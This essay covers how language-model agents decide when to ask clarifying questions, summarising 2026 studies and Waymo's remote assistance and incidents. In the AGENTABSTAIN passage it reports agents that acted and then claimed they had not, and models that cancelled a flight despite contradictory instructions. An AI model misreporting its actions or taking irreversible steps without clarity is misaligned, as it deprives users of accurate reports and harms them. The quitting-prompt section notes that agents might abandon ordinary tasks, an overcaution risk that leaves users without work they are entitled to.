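A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, code editor or email account, which it uses to carry out instructions in ordinary language. Those instructions are often incomplete. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 actions on a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters.

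A few labels can settle what "cow" means because the answer stays the same for every later picture. But what "quarter" means depends on the user and perhaps on the report. Training data can't supply that answer in advance, because only the user knows it until someone asks, and the next request will leave out something else. Training can give the agent a sensible default, but if 80% of users mean calendar quarters, an agent that always assumes so is still wrong for the other 20%.

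Training can also teach the agent to notice missing information and ask a good question about it, and these skills carry over from one request to the next. The agent should usually look for the information before asking, because some gaps can be filled without a question. For example, it might find the dates of the company's financial year in a shared folder.

### Choosing a question by expected information gain

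Suppose a user writes "send the quarterly figures to Maria". The agent thinks fiscal and calendar quarters equally likely. It also finds two Marias in the address book, and judges that the user means the colleague with 90% probability and the client with 10%. The expected information gain of a question is the amount by which the answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty about the user's goal G:

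information gain = H(G) − E[ H(G | answer) ]

H is again entropy, and E averages over the user's possible answers. Mindermann and colleagues used the same measure to choose their questions for reward designers. In this example, the agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the quarters and 0.47 bits about Maria.

| Question | Expected information gain | Expected damage prevented |
|---|---|---|
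| "Fiscal or calendar quarters?" | 1 bit | $10 |
| "Which Maria?" | 0.47 bits | $100 |
| "Could you give me more detail?" | 0 bits, if the user only repeats the request | $0 |

The values in the last column are based on the assumption that correcting the wrong quarters would cost $20 and sending the figures to the client would do $1,000 of damage. The question about Maria is then worth ten times as much as the one about quarters, although it yields less than half the information. Information gain helps identify vague questions, but an agent that can do damage also has to consider the stakes, as in the general cost rule for asking. Here the agent could put both questions in one message.

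Real requests have an endless number of possible goals and replies, so nobody can calculate the average exactly. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, instead train a small model to ask questions on an agent's behalf. During training they know the user's real goal, so they can reward each question by how much more probable the goal becomes once the user has replied:

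reward = (1/L) × [ log P(goal | conversation, question, reply) − log P(goal | conversation) ]

L is the length of the goal in tokens. A model that asks nothing gets a reward of zero, and a pointless question can bring the reward below zero if the extra text distracts the model. The simulated user reveals information only in reply to specific, relevant questions. If the user were more forthcoming, the model could get high rewards by asking for "more detail" every time.

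They tested the result on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Before training, the small model asked 4.2 questions per task, and the agent it assisted succeeded slightly less often than with no questions at all. After training, it asked 1.3 questions per task, and the agent succeeded 17.8% of the time, compared with 15.4% without questions. There was little more to gain, because that agent succeeded only 18% of the time even when given the user's full intentions at the start. Averaged over five agents, the success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%.

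### How CIGAsk trains a model to ask

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) uses separate rewards for when to ask and what to ask. Its method, CIGAsk, first trains a small open model, Qwen2.5, to imitate about 1,300 conversations that include clarifying questions. After this stage, the model still answered every question on the main test without asking for clarification.

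The model then practises on questions from existing datasets. Each round has five steps:

1. The model makes five separate attempts at the same question. It can ask the user up to three clarifying questions in each attempt before it answers. GPT-4o plays the user and knows what the user means.
2. Each attempt earns between 0 and 1 point, depending on how closely the words of the final answer match the right one.
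3. For every clarifying question, a frozen copy of the model calculates the probability of the right answer twice, once with the user's reply and once with the reply deleted. The clarifying question earns a reward based on the difference.
4. The attempt gains or loses 0.3 points depending on whether the model asked anything and whether the dataset marks the original question as ambiguous.
5. The training procedure makes the behaviour in above-average attempts more likely. The reward from step 3 counts only towards the clarifying question that earned it.

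The reward in step 3 is

0.3 × [ log P(right answer | with reply) − log P(right answer | without reply) ]

If the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 60%, the clarifying question scores 0.3 × log 3, or about 0.33 points. If the user only repeats the request, the probability hardly changes and the score is close to zero.

In one example, a user asked for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table listed figures for 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019 and gave the right figure.

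Step 4 follows this scheme:

| Original question | Model asks | Model does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The model loses 0.6 points for a wrong decision on an ambiguous question and 0.3 on a clear one. Without this bonus, a model that never asks for clarification would get nothing from step 3 and might never learn that asking helps.

The main test had 1,952 questions about financial tables and text. The table compares the 7-billion-parameter model, the larger of the two trained, with versions that skipped part of the training.

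| Version | Answer score (0 to 1) | Asks about ambiguous questions | Asks about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with a prompt that lets it choose | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Example conversations only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk without the bonus for when to ask | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for what to ask | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Full CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

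Most of the model's questions result from the bonus, and the information reward makes them more useful. The answer score fell to 0.607 when the probabilities used to judge the questions came from the model under training instead of a frozen copy.

These results come from small models and a simulated user who always knows the answer and cooperates. Real users may misunderstand the question or not know what they want. The bonus also requires every training question to be labeled as ambiguous or not, and people will sometimes disagree about the labels.

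Developers who use a commercial model through an interface often cannot train it this way. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) uses a prompt instead. At each step, the agent reports its confidence in its next action and, separately, its doubt about whether the request is complete. It asks the user a question only when that doubt passes a threshold. An agent choosing among many similar shirts may have low confidence in its action even though the request is clear, so asking the user would not help much. An agent told only to "find me a shirt" needs to know the size.

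Matsnev tested five models on simulated household tasks, half of them deliberately incomplete. The score combined the share of the agent's questions that were necessary with the share of incomplete tasks on which it asked a question. On average, the method scored 73% higher than a single confidence rating. It still depends on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty, and models tend to be overconfident.

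### Recognising ambiguity but answering anyway

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested whether models act on the ambiguity they can recognise. They took 1,000 questions from a dataset, 575 of which annotators had marked as ambiguous. One example is "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. Ten models answered the questions and, in a separate test, judged whether each question was ambiguous.

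When asked whether questions were ambiguous, most models correctly identified between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer questions, they nearly always gave an answer. Even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so in only about 5% of their responses to ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made their answers more accurate, but they asked clarifying questions even less often.

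The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so part of their apparent recognition was a general tendency to say "ambiguous". In the answering test, the models were also told to answer directly, which discourages questions, but this wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Su and Cardie suspect that training is responsible, because human raters have tended to reward answers that look helpful. The models were old by the time of the study, and the newest was GPT-4.1.

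*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 more recent models as agents with tools. The benchmark contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking and file management. In one task of each pair, the agent has everything it needs and should act. The other task differs in a single detail, such as missing information or a broken tool, and the agent should refuse or ask. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

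The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and correctly held back in 59.1% of those that did not. A model that completed one task of a pair was no more likely to hold back on the other, and if anything was slightly less likely to.

Ambiguous instructions were of intermediate difficulty. On average, the models passed 51% of the pairs in which the instruction lacked a necessary detail, and 39% of those in which it allowed more than one action. They passed 28% when the agent came across conflicting evidence during the task, but 67% when it lacked the right tool. Perhaps a missing tool is easier to notice than a contradiction or a second possible meaning.

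In 17.8% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent took no harmful action but never told the user what was wrong. In 19.7% it went ahead as if nothing were missing. In another 2.6% it acted and then claimed it had not. This is worse than an open mistake because the user has no reason to check. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

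Language models wrote the tasks and GPT-5.4 helped grade the results, so some errors may come from the test rather than the agents. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and each rated at least 94% of them as well designed, so faulty tasks are unlikely to explain most of the failures.

### Telling agents to quit

A few sentences in the prompt can make agents more likely to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 144 scenarios with simulated tools, including bank accounts, door locks and medical records. The users' instructions were well meant but left out important details. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to give Alice Smith delivery access, and the agent could let in the wrong person.

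The study compared three prompts. The ordinary prompt did not mention quitting, the second added that the agent could quit at any time, and the third said that it must quit if it could not rule out harm or needed more information to act safely. An agent that quit had to explain its concern so the user could supply what was missing and start again.

Another model scored each run for safety and helpfulness, both from 0 to 3. Mere permission to quit raised average safety by 0.17. The strict instruction raised it by 0.40, from 0.78 to 1.18, and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The models reacted very differently:

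| Model | Runs in which it quit under the strict prompt | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | +1.22 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | +0.97 | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | +0.33 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | −0.04 | +0.03 |

The small loss of helpfulness is not very surprising, because average helpfulness was only 1.0 out of 3 to begin with and the agents were quitting many tasks they would have done badly. The researchers had also chosen every scenario for its hidden risk. An agent that must quit whenever it cannot rule out harm might abandon many ordinary tasks too, but the experiment included none, so it did not test this. Developers can easily try the prompt on their own tasks and count how often the agent quits without good reason.

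### When the missing information arrives

An agent that asks for clarification halfway through a task may have to discard much of its work. Gulati and colleagues measured how the value of an answer depends on when the agent receives it. They took 84 incomplete versions of tasks from three benchmarks and supplied the missing information themselves, so the result did not depend on whether the agent asked for it.

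Each version ran under seven conditions. The agent received the full instruction at the start, never received the missing part, or received it in a message 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. These percentages are based on the number of actions the same model usually needed with the full instruction. With three attempts per condition and three or four models per benchmark, the experiment took more than 6,000 runs.

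The missing part could be the goal (what to produce), an input (which data to use), a constraint (a rule or limit) or background context. For the two benchmarks with the clearest results, the table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks that use tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real software.

| Benchmark and missing part | Never given | Given at the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
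|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

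On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal after 10% of the task raised an agent's success rate from 0.40 to 0.78, almost as high as when it knew the goal from the start. Most of the benefit was gone by 30%, and all of it by 70%. An agent that chooses the wrong kind of output at the start has usually built the rest of its work around that choice.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs stays useful for longer, until about the middle of the task. This is plausible, since an agent can explore a database while it works and may find the right table unaided, but the evidence is thin. At the halfway point on MCP-Atlas, information about an input raised success by 3 percentage points and information about the goal raised it by 4. On the third benchmark, a simulated office called TheAgentCompany, input information raised success from 0.19 to 0.25 at the halfway point, while goal information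 did not help. However, the agents failed most of those tasks even with full instructions.

Gulati and colleagues found that learning the goal 90% of the way through a SWE-Bench Pro task still raised agents' success from 0.46 to 0.71. Late information about inputs and constraints helped too. These results contradict the claim in their abstract that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than if it had never asked. On MCP-Atlas, late information about inputs did coincide with lower success, 0.25 compared with 0.33, but that comparison is based on about 28 combinations of model and task.

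Reversibility may explain part of the difference. Gulati and colleagues assume that information loses value as the agent commits itself:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of actions so far that depended on the missing information. If that share is 60%, at most 40% of the original value should remain. The formula treats those actions as impossible to undo, but a programmer or an agent can rewrite wrong code before submitting it. The measurements also overstate the value of late information in some cases, because some repairs normally took a single action, and the messages meant for the 10% and 90% points both arrived after that first action.

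Even when late answers helped, some of the work done before them was wasted. In the office tasks, up to 22% of the work done before a message was unnecessary when the message came 90% of the way through, compared with none when it came at 10%. It therefore makes sense for an agent to settle the goal in its first few actions, and still to ask later if a doubt arises and the work can be changed.

The agents did not follow that pattern on their own. In 300 further sessions on incomplete office tasks, they could ask a simulated user for help, and the prompt warned them that information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at about the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as asking too much. But every task lacked information, so its failure to ask in nearly half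 the sessions seems at least as serious.

Newer models have since replaced all of these. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, tested nine later ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 100 projects based on real freelance programming jobs. The agent had to put all its questions to a simulated client before writing any code. For two of the models, the researchers also measured success without questions and with complete requirements:

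| Model | No questions | After asking questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions at the start therefore recovered more than half of the loss caused by the missing information. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, completing 67% of the projects after asking. The prompt told the agents to clarify the important details, so the results show how well they ask when told to, but not how often they would ask unprompted.

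Asking every question at the start also has limits. In the real conversations behind these projects, 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest emerged later, perhaps because some clients did not know what they wanted until they saw a draft.

### Needless questions

An agent can avoid wrong assumptions by asking about everything, but this wastes the user's time and may not improve the result. One of CIGAsk's baseline prompts, which made the model ask a question before every answer, scored 0.177, compared with 0.312 for a prompt that always answered directly. Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions per task and found that success rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell. They suspect that irrelevant exchanges distract the agent.

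When ambiguity is rare, even a selective model can make mostly unnecessary requests for clarification, because clear questions far outnumber ambiguous ones. About 16% of the questions in CIGAsk's main dataset are ambiguous. At the rates in its test, for every 1,000 such questions it would request clarification on 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones, so about 61% of its requests would be unnecessary. It requested clarification less often on two sets of general-knowledge questions that it had not trained on, at rates of only 6% and 9%.

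*CONTRA* (2026) describes a direct way to filter an agent's questions in programming tasks. The method first drops questions that are irrelevant or already answered. It then writes programs for the different possible replies, runs them and keeps a question only if the programs behave differently. If a user asks for a list of customers without specifying the order, and every later step sorts the list anyway, the reply cannot change the result, so the agent need not ask. In tests with four coding agents, the method balanced missed and needless questions better than the alternatives tested. The method has to generate and run extra programs, which is harder to arrange for a task such as sending an email.

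An agent can also state its assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, counts this separately from asking the user and from failing to notice the ambiguity. A report that begins "I have assumed calendar quarters" lets the user correct the assumption without answering a question first. This works well when the output is easy to redo, but not when the agent has already sent figures to the wrong person.

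Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of how often these problems arose in ordinary use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from late 2025 to early 2026. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. The more experienced users were also about twice as likely to let the agent act without approving each step, so they seem to have moved from checking everything in advance to stepping in when something went wrong.

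Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 stops and 500,000 interruptions by cause:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
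| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To obtain passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to do the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Anthropic acknowledges that some of the agent's questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed, but the records do not show how many. The interruptions give a rough idea of how often the agent failed to ask a useful question. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they interrupted to supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns, and a well-chosen question might have prevented some of those interruptions. A question at the start would have been less useful to users who changed their requirements partway through,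 since many of them had probably not yet changed their minds.

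## Driverless taxis as a test of the whole procedure

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself with nobody at the wheel. Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo runs the largest American fleet. Its cars rely on long training before release, software that detects when the car is uncertain, people who respond to its requests for guidance, and pulling over as a fallback. Waymo's incidents therefore provide some evidence of how these parts work together at scale.

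An incident can happen because the developers did not foresee the case, because they foresaw it but did not train the car enough for it, or because the car recognised it but the car or the company responded badly. Only an unforeseen case directly supports the argument that unfamiliar inputs will keep arising however thorough the training.

### What remote assistants do

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how people remotely assist their vehicles. Waymo, Tesla and the driverless truck developer Aurora (2026) were among those that replied.

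According to Waymo's letter, the company's assistants do not watch the cars. A car that meets an ambiguous situation sends a request to a shared pool, sometimes even when it could proceed with confidence. An assistant certified for that kind of request answers it or suggests a path, usually within seconds. Requests range from checking whether the cabin is clean to finding a way around an obstacle. The car keeps driving itself while it waits and resolves the vast majority of its requests before an answer arrives. It can also reject the advice or delay acting on it. In one example, a car waited for a cyclist to pass before taking the path an assistant had suggested.

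Waymo's assistants cannot steer its cars. A specialist team can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 Waymo had used this tool only in training. Tesla's staff also wait for a request from a car or rider, but they have more control. According to Tesla's letter, they can change the car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it themselves at up to 10 miles per hour. This can free a car that would otherwise have to wait for someone to come and move it.

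Direct control depends more on a fast connection. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the replies, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 miles per hour, a car travels about 1.3 metres in that time. Such a delay matters much less when the person only answers a question and the car does the driving.

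The companies also have to plan for answers that come late or not at all. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe without an answer, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, puts fewer cars into service if its assistants have too much work. Waymo's cars can look for a place to pull over if they lose their connection, but a car with a good connection may still wait a long time for an answer.

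### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Some press reports mistook this for the total number of assistants Waymo employs. Filling 70 posts day and night takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or 294 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness.

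There are thus about 43 cars for each assistant on duty. None of the seven companies told Markey how often its vehicles ask for help, so any estimate of the workload needs an assumption. Suppose each car sends one request every two hours and each request takes a minute. The share of an assistant's time that this fills is

43 cars × 0.5 requests an hour × 1 minute ÷ 60 minutes = 36%

With 70 people sharing the requests, a car would rarely wait. But if every car sent requests ten times as often, handling them would take 3.6 times the time available.

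The queue would eventually stop growing, because a car that is waiting for an answer sends no new questions. An assistant who answers one question a minute could reach each of the 43 cars once every 43 minutes. Each car would drive for 12 minutes before its next question and then wait 31 minutes for the answer, so about 72% of the fleet would be waiting at any moment.

Waymo could prevent this by having about 250 assistants on duty or by removing 72% of the requests. Better training would make an overload less likely but would not rule it out. If training halved the normal rate of requests, the everyday workload would fall from 36% to 18% of the assistants' available time, but a tenfold surge would still require 1.8 times the time available.

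An annual average would hardly show the problem. At the assumed rate, the fleet makes about 13 million requests a year, and one hour at ten times that rate would add at most 13,500 requests, or 0.1%. The missing mass also does not show whether the unfamiliar inputs will all arrive on the same evening.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation left nearly a third of San Francisco without power, and traffic lights went dark across the affected area. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes sent an assistant a request to confirm that it could go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution during early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

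In a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) describes how the checks failed this time. The first signals went dark around noon, and the cars handled them without notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed, leaving some cars waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park its cars or call them back to the depot.

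Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that Waymo recorded as needing outside help. The Voice of San Francisco reported that some cars stopped more than once. Some stops had other causes, such as congestion. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the others, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports 62 retrievals by Waymo's own crews and tow trucks. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

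At the assumed rates, a power cut in one city could occupy all the assistants who serve the whole fleet. If all 829 cars had been out at once, and the rest of a 3,000-car fleet had requested help at the normal rate, one request from each of the 829 every 16 minutes would have kept all 70 assistants fully occupied. That rate is plausible where a car meets a dark signal every few blocks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that mobile networks failed too, so lost connections may have added to the trouble, but Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog.

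The city's transport agency, SFMTA, says in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) that it counted 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because stopping new rides did not clear the cars already in the road. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of the time on hold, in one case for most of 53 minutes.

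SFMTA accepts that it cannot cleanly separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut. It also believes its count is too low, because its staff had more urgent work than filing reports.

Waymo's developers had planned for dark signals, and the cars generally recognised them, though Waymo called the situation a novel challenge. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, calls the conditions unusual but foreseeable. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

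That explanation of the backlog seems right, but the design of the cars made it worse. Waiting at an intersection is a tolerable fallback for one car for a few seconds, but not for many cars at once when nobody knows how long the answer will take. Smith adds that managing a queue badly can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Photographs of the jams show some robotaxis blocking others, and answering a blocked car doesn't help until the car in front has moved.

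Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark a whole region as having lost power, which gives the cars more context and reduces their need to request confirmation. Marking a region uses people's time much better than confirming each intersection separately, because it can replace thousands of answers. This approach still depends on someone learning of the power cut early enough.

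### A wrong answer at a school bus

Help came late during the power cut, but in January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, got a prompt answer that was wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo, which had no passengers, was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it illegally, and nobody was hurt.

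The car detected its uncertainty, took a safe action and sent the human assistant a sensible question, but the assistant made a mistake. The assistant worked in Michigan, so the error cannot be blamed on Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines, which had worried San Francisco's officials.

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Markey argues in his report that this incident casts doubt on that claim, and the doubt is justified for questions of this type. A car can check a proposed path against its own sensors, as it did with the cyclist. But it sent the question about the bus because its software had not determined the answer, so it had little basis for overruling the reply.

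The two mistakes also differ greatly in severity. Wrongly answering "yes" makes the car wait, but wrongly answering "no" could kill a child. Waymo could require two assistants to agree before a car leaves a stop of this kind. If each wrongly answered "no" 2% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in one case in 2,500, compared with one in 50 for a single assistant. In practice, both might misread the same unclear picture, and the second check would lengthen the queue.

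Assistants' mistakes are probably only part of the problem with school buses. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus, then set off again before it had turned off its lights and withdrawn its stop arm. In November 2026, NHTSA, the federal agency that oversees vehicle recalls, began investigating whether the update had failed, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

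### The freeway ban of November 2026

Waymo began carrying passengers in driverless cars on California's freeways in November 2025. Its cars soon began entering lanes that road crews had closed. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes six incidents in Phoenix in which cars missed signs for closed ramps. In May 2026, another seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco.

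Waymo paused its freeway rides that month and issued a recall in June, again as a software update. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company gives two possible causes: a car might fail to recognise the construction zone or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo resumed freeway rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

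On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles conducting a traffic break on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car weaves across all the lanes with its lights on to hold back the traffic behind it, often so crews can clear the road ahead.

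California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) responded on 11 November by barring Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways until the company shows that it has fixed the problem. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incidents had come after Waymo's corrections for the earlier ones. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the company suspended freeway rides the same day in every market that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its rides on city streets continued.

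On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall. The other concerns intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had completed the update for this second recall on 6 November.

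Closed lanes were a known problem by November, since the same failure had caused a recall in June. It is not clear whether the cars on Route 101 failed to recognise the closures, which would mean they needed better training, or recognised them but ranked another hazard higher, which would mean they handled a known case badly.

No two construction sites have the same layout, but a driver who understands cones and closure signs can cope with a new arrangement of them. A well-trained system should therefore treat these sites as a single kind of input, rather than each one as new. The repeated failures suggest that the cars had not learned the general rule, or did not always apply it.

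Remote assistance offers little protection against freeway lane closures, because Waymo's assistants respond only to requests and a car that fails to detect a closure won't send one. Waymo could make its cars request help whenever they detect cones near a freeway lane, but this would send many more requests to the same 70 people, and the power cut was a reason to reduce requests. Software that identifies closures more reliably would ease both problems.

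The traffic break comes closest to a novel case. Traffic breaks are uncommon enough that Hogan's first one was confusing, and the car may have had few examples to learn from. But California police use them regularly, so developers could have collected or simulated examples. Hogan didn't know the rule but coped by slowing down and staying behind the patrol car. A similarly cautious default would have been enough for the Waymo.

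| Incident | Had developers foreseen the case? | Did the car recognise it? | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark traffic signals | Yes | Yes | Slow answers, and cars that waited in the road |
| School bus in Austin | Yes | It stopped, then asked | An assistant's wrong answer |
| Closed freeway lanes | Yes, at the latest by June | Unclear | Too little training, or the wrong priority |
| Police traffic break | Unclear | Unclear | Too little training |
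| Obstructed traffic officer | Unclear | At first | Too little training on this combination |

None of the five is clearly a case that nobody could have foreseen, so they do little to support the argument from novelty. They are not strong evidence against it either, because incidents tend to become public when a car blocks a road or breaks a law, and regulators pay most attention to failures that recur. If a car encounters something entirely new, sends a request for advice and drives on safely, the only trace may be an entry in Waymo's records. Those records would be a much better test, because Waymo could sort the requests by kind and count the kinds that had occurred only once.

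### Miles driven and crashes

These incidents do not measure how safe the cars are overall. In its February letter to Markey, Waymo reported that over its first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that by November the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries. Waymo also says the November freeway closures led to no collisions or injuries.

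The fleet was driving more than four million miles a week by February. At that rate, the 13 entries into construction zones in April and May come to about one every 2.7 million miles. The rate per freeway mile must have been higher, because the 2.7 million miles include city streets.

Raw crash counts can mislead. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) notes that Waymo's cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes reported in California in 2026 up to 19 November. Waymo's share is high partly because it drives much more than its competitors, and being involved in a crash does not mean causing it. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, but that its crash rate per million miles is falling.

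The school-bus figures have the same weakness. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least two dozen violations by Waymos in Austin, while Waymo points to more than 10,000 a year by human drivers there. Human drivers encounter far more school buses, so a fair comparison would need the number of encounters for each group.

Crash rates also leave out some of the harm in these incidents. The car that held up an ambulance for 40 minutes did not hit anything, so it added nothing to Waymo's crash rate. Because the rate is an average over mostly ordinary driving, a fleet can crash much less often than human drivers overall and still be dangerous to a road crew working behind cones.
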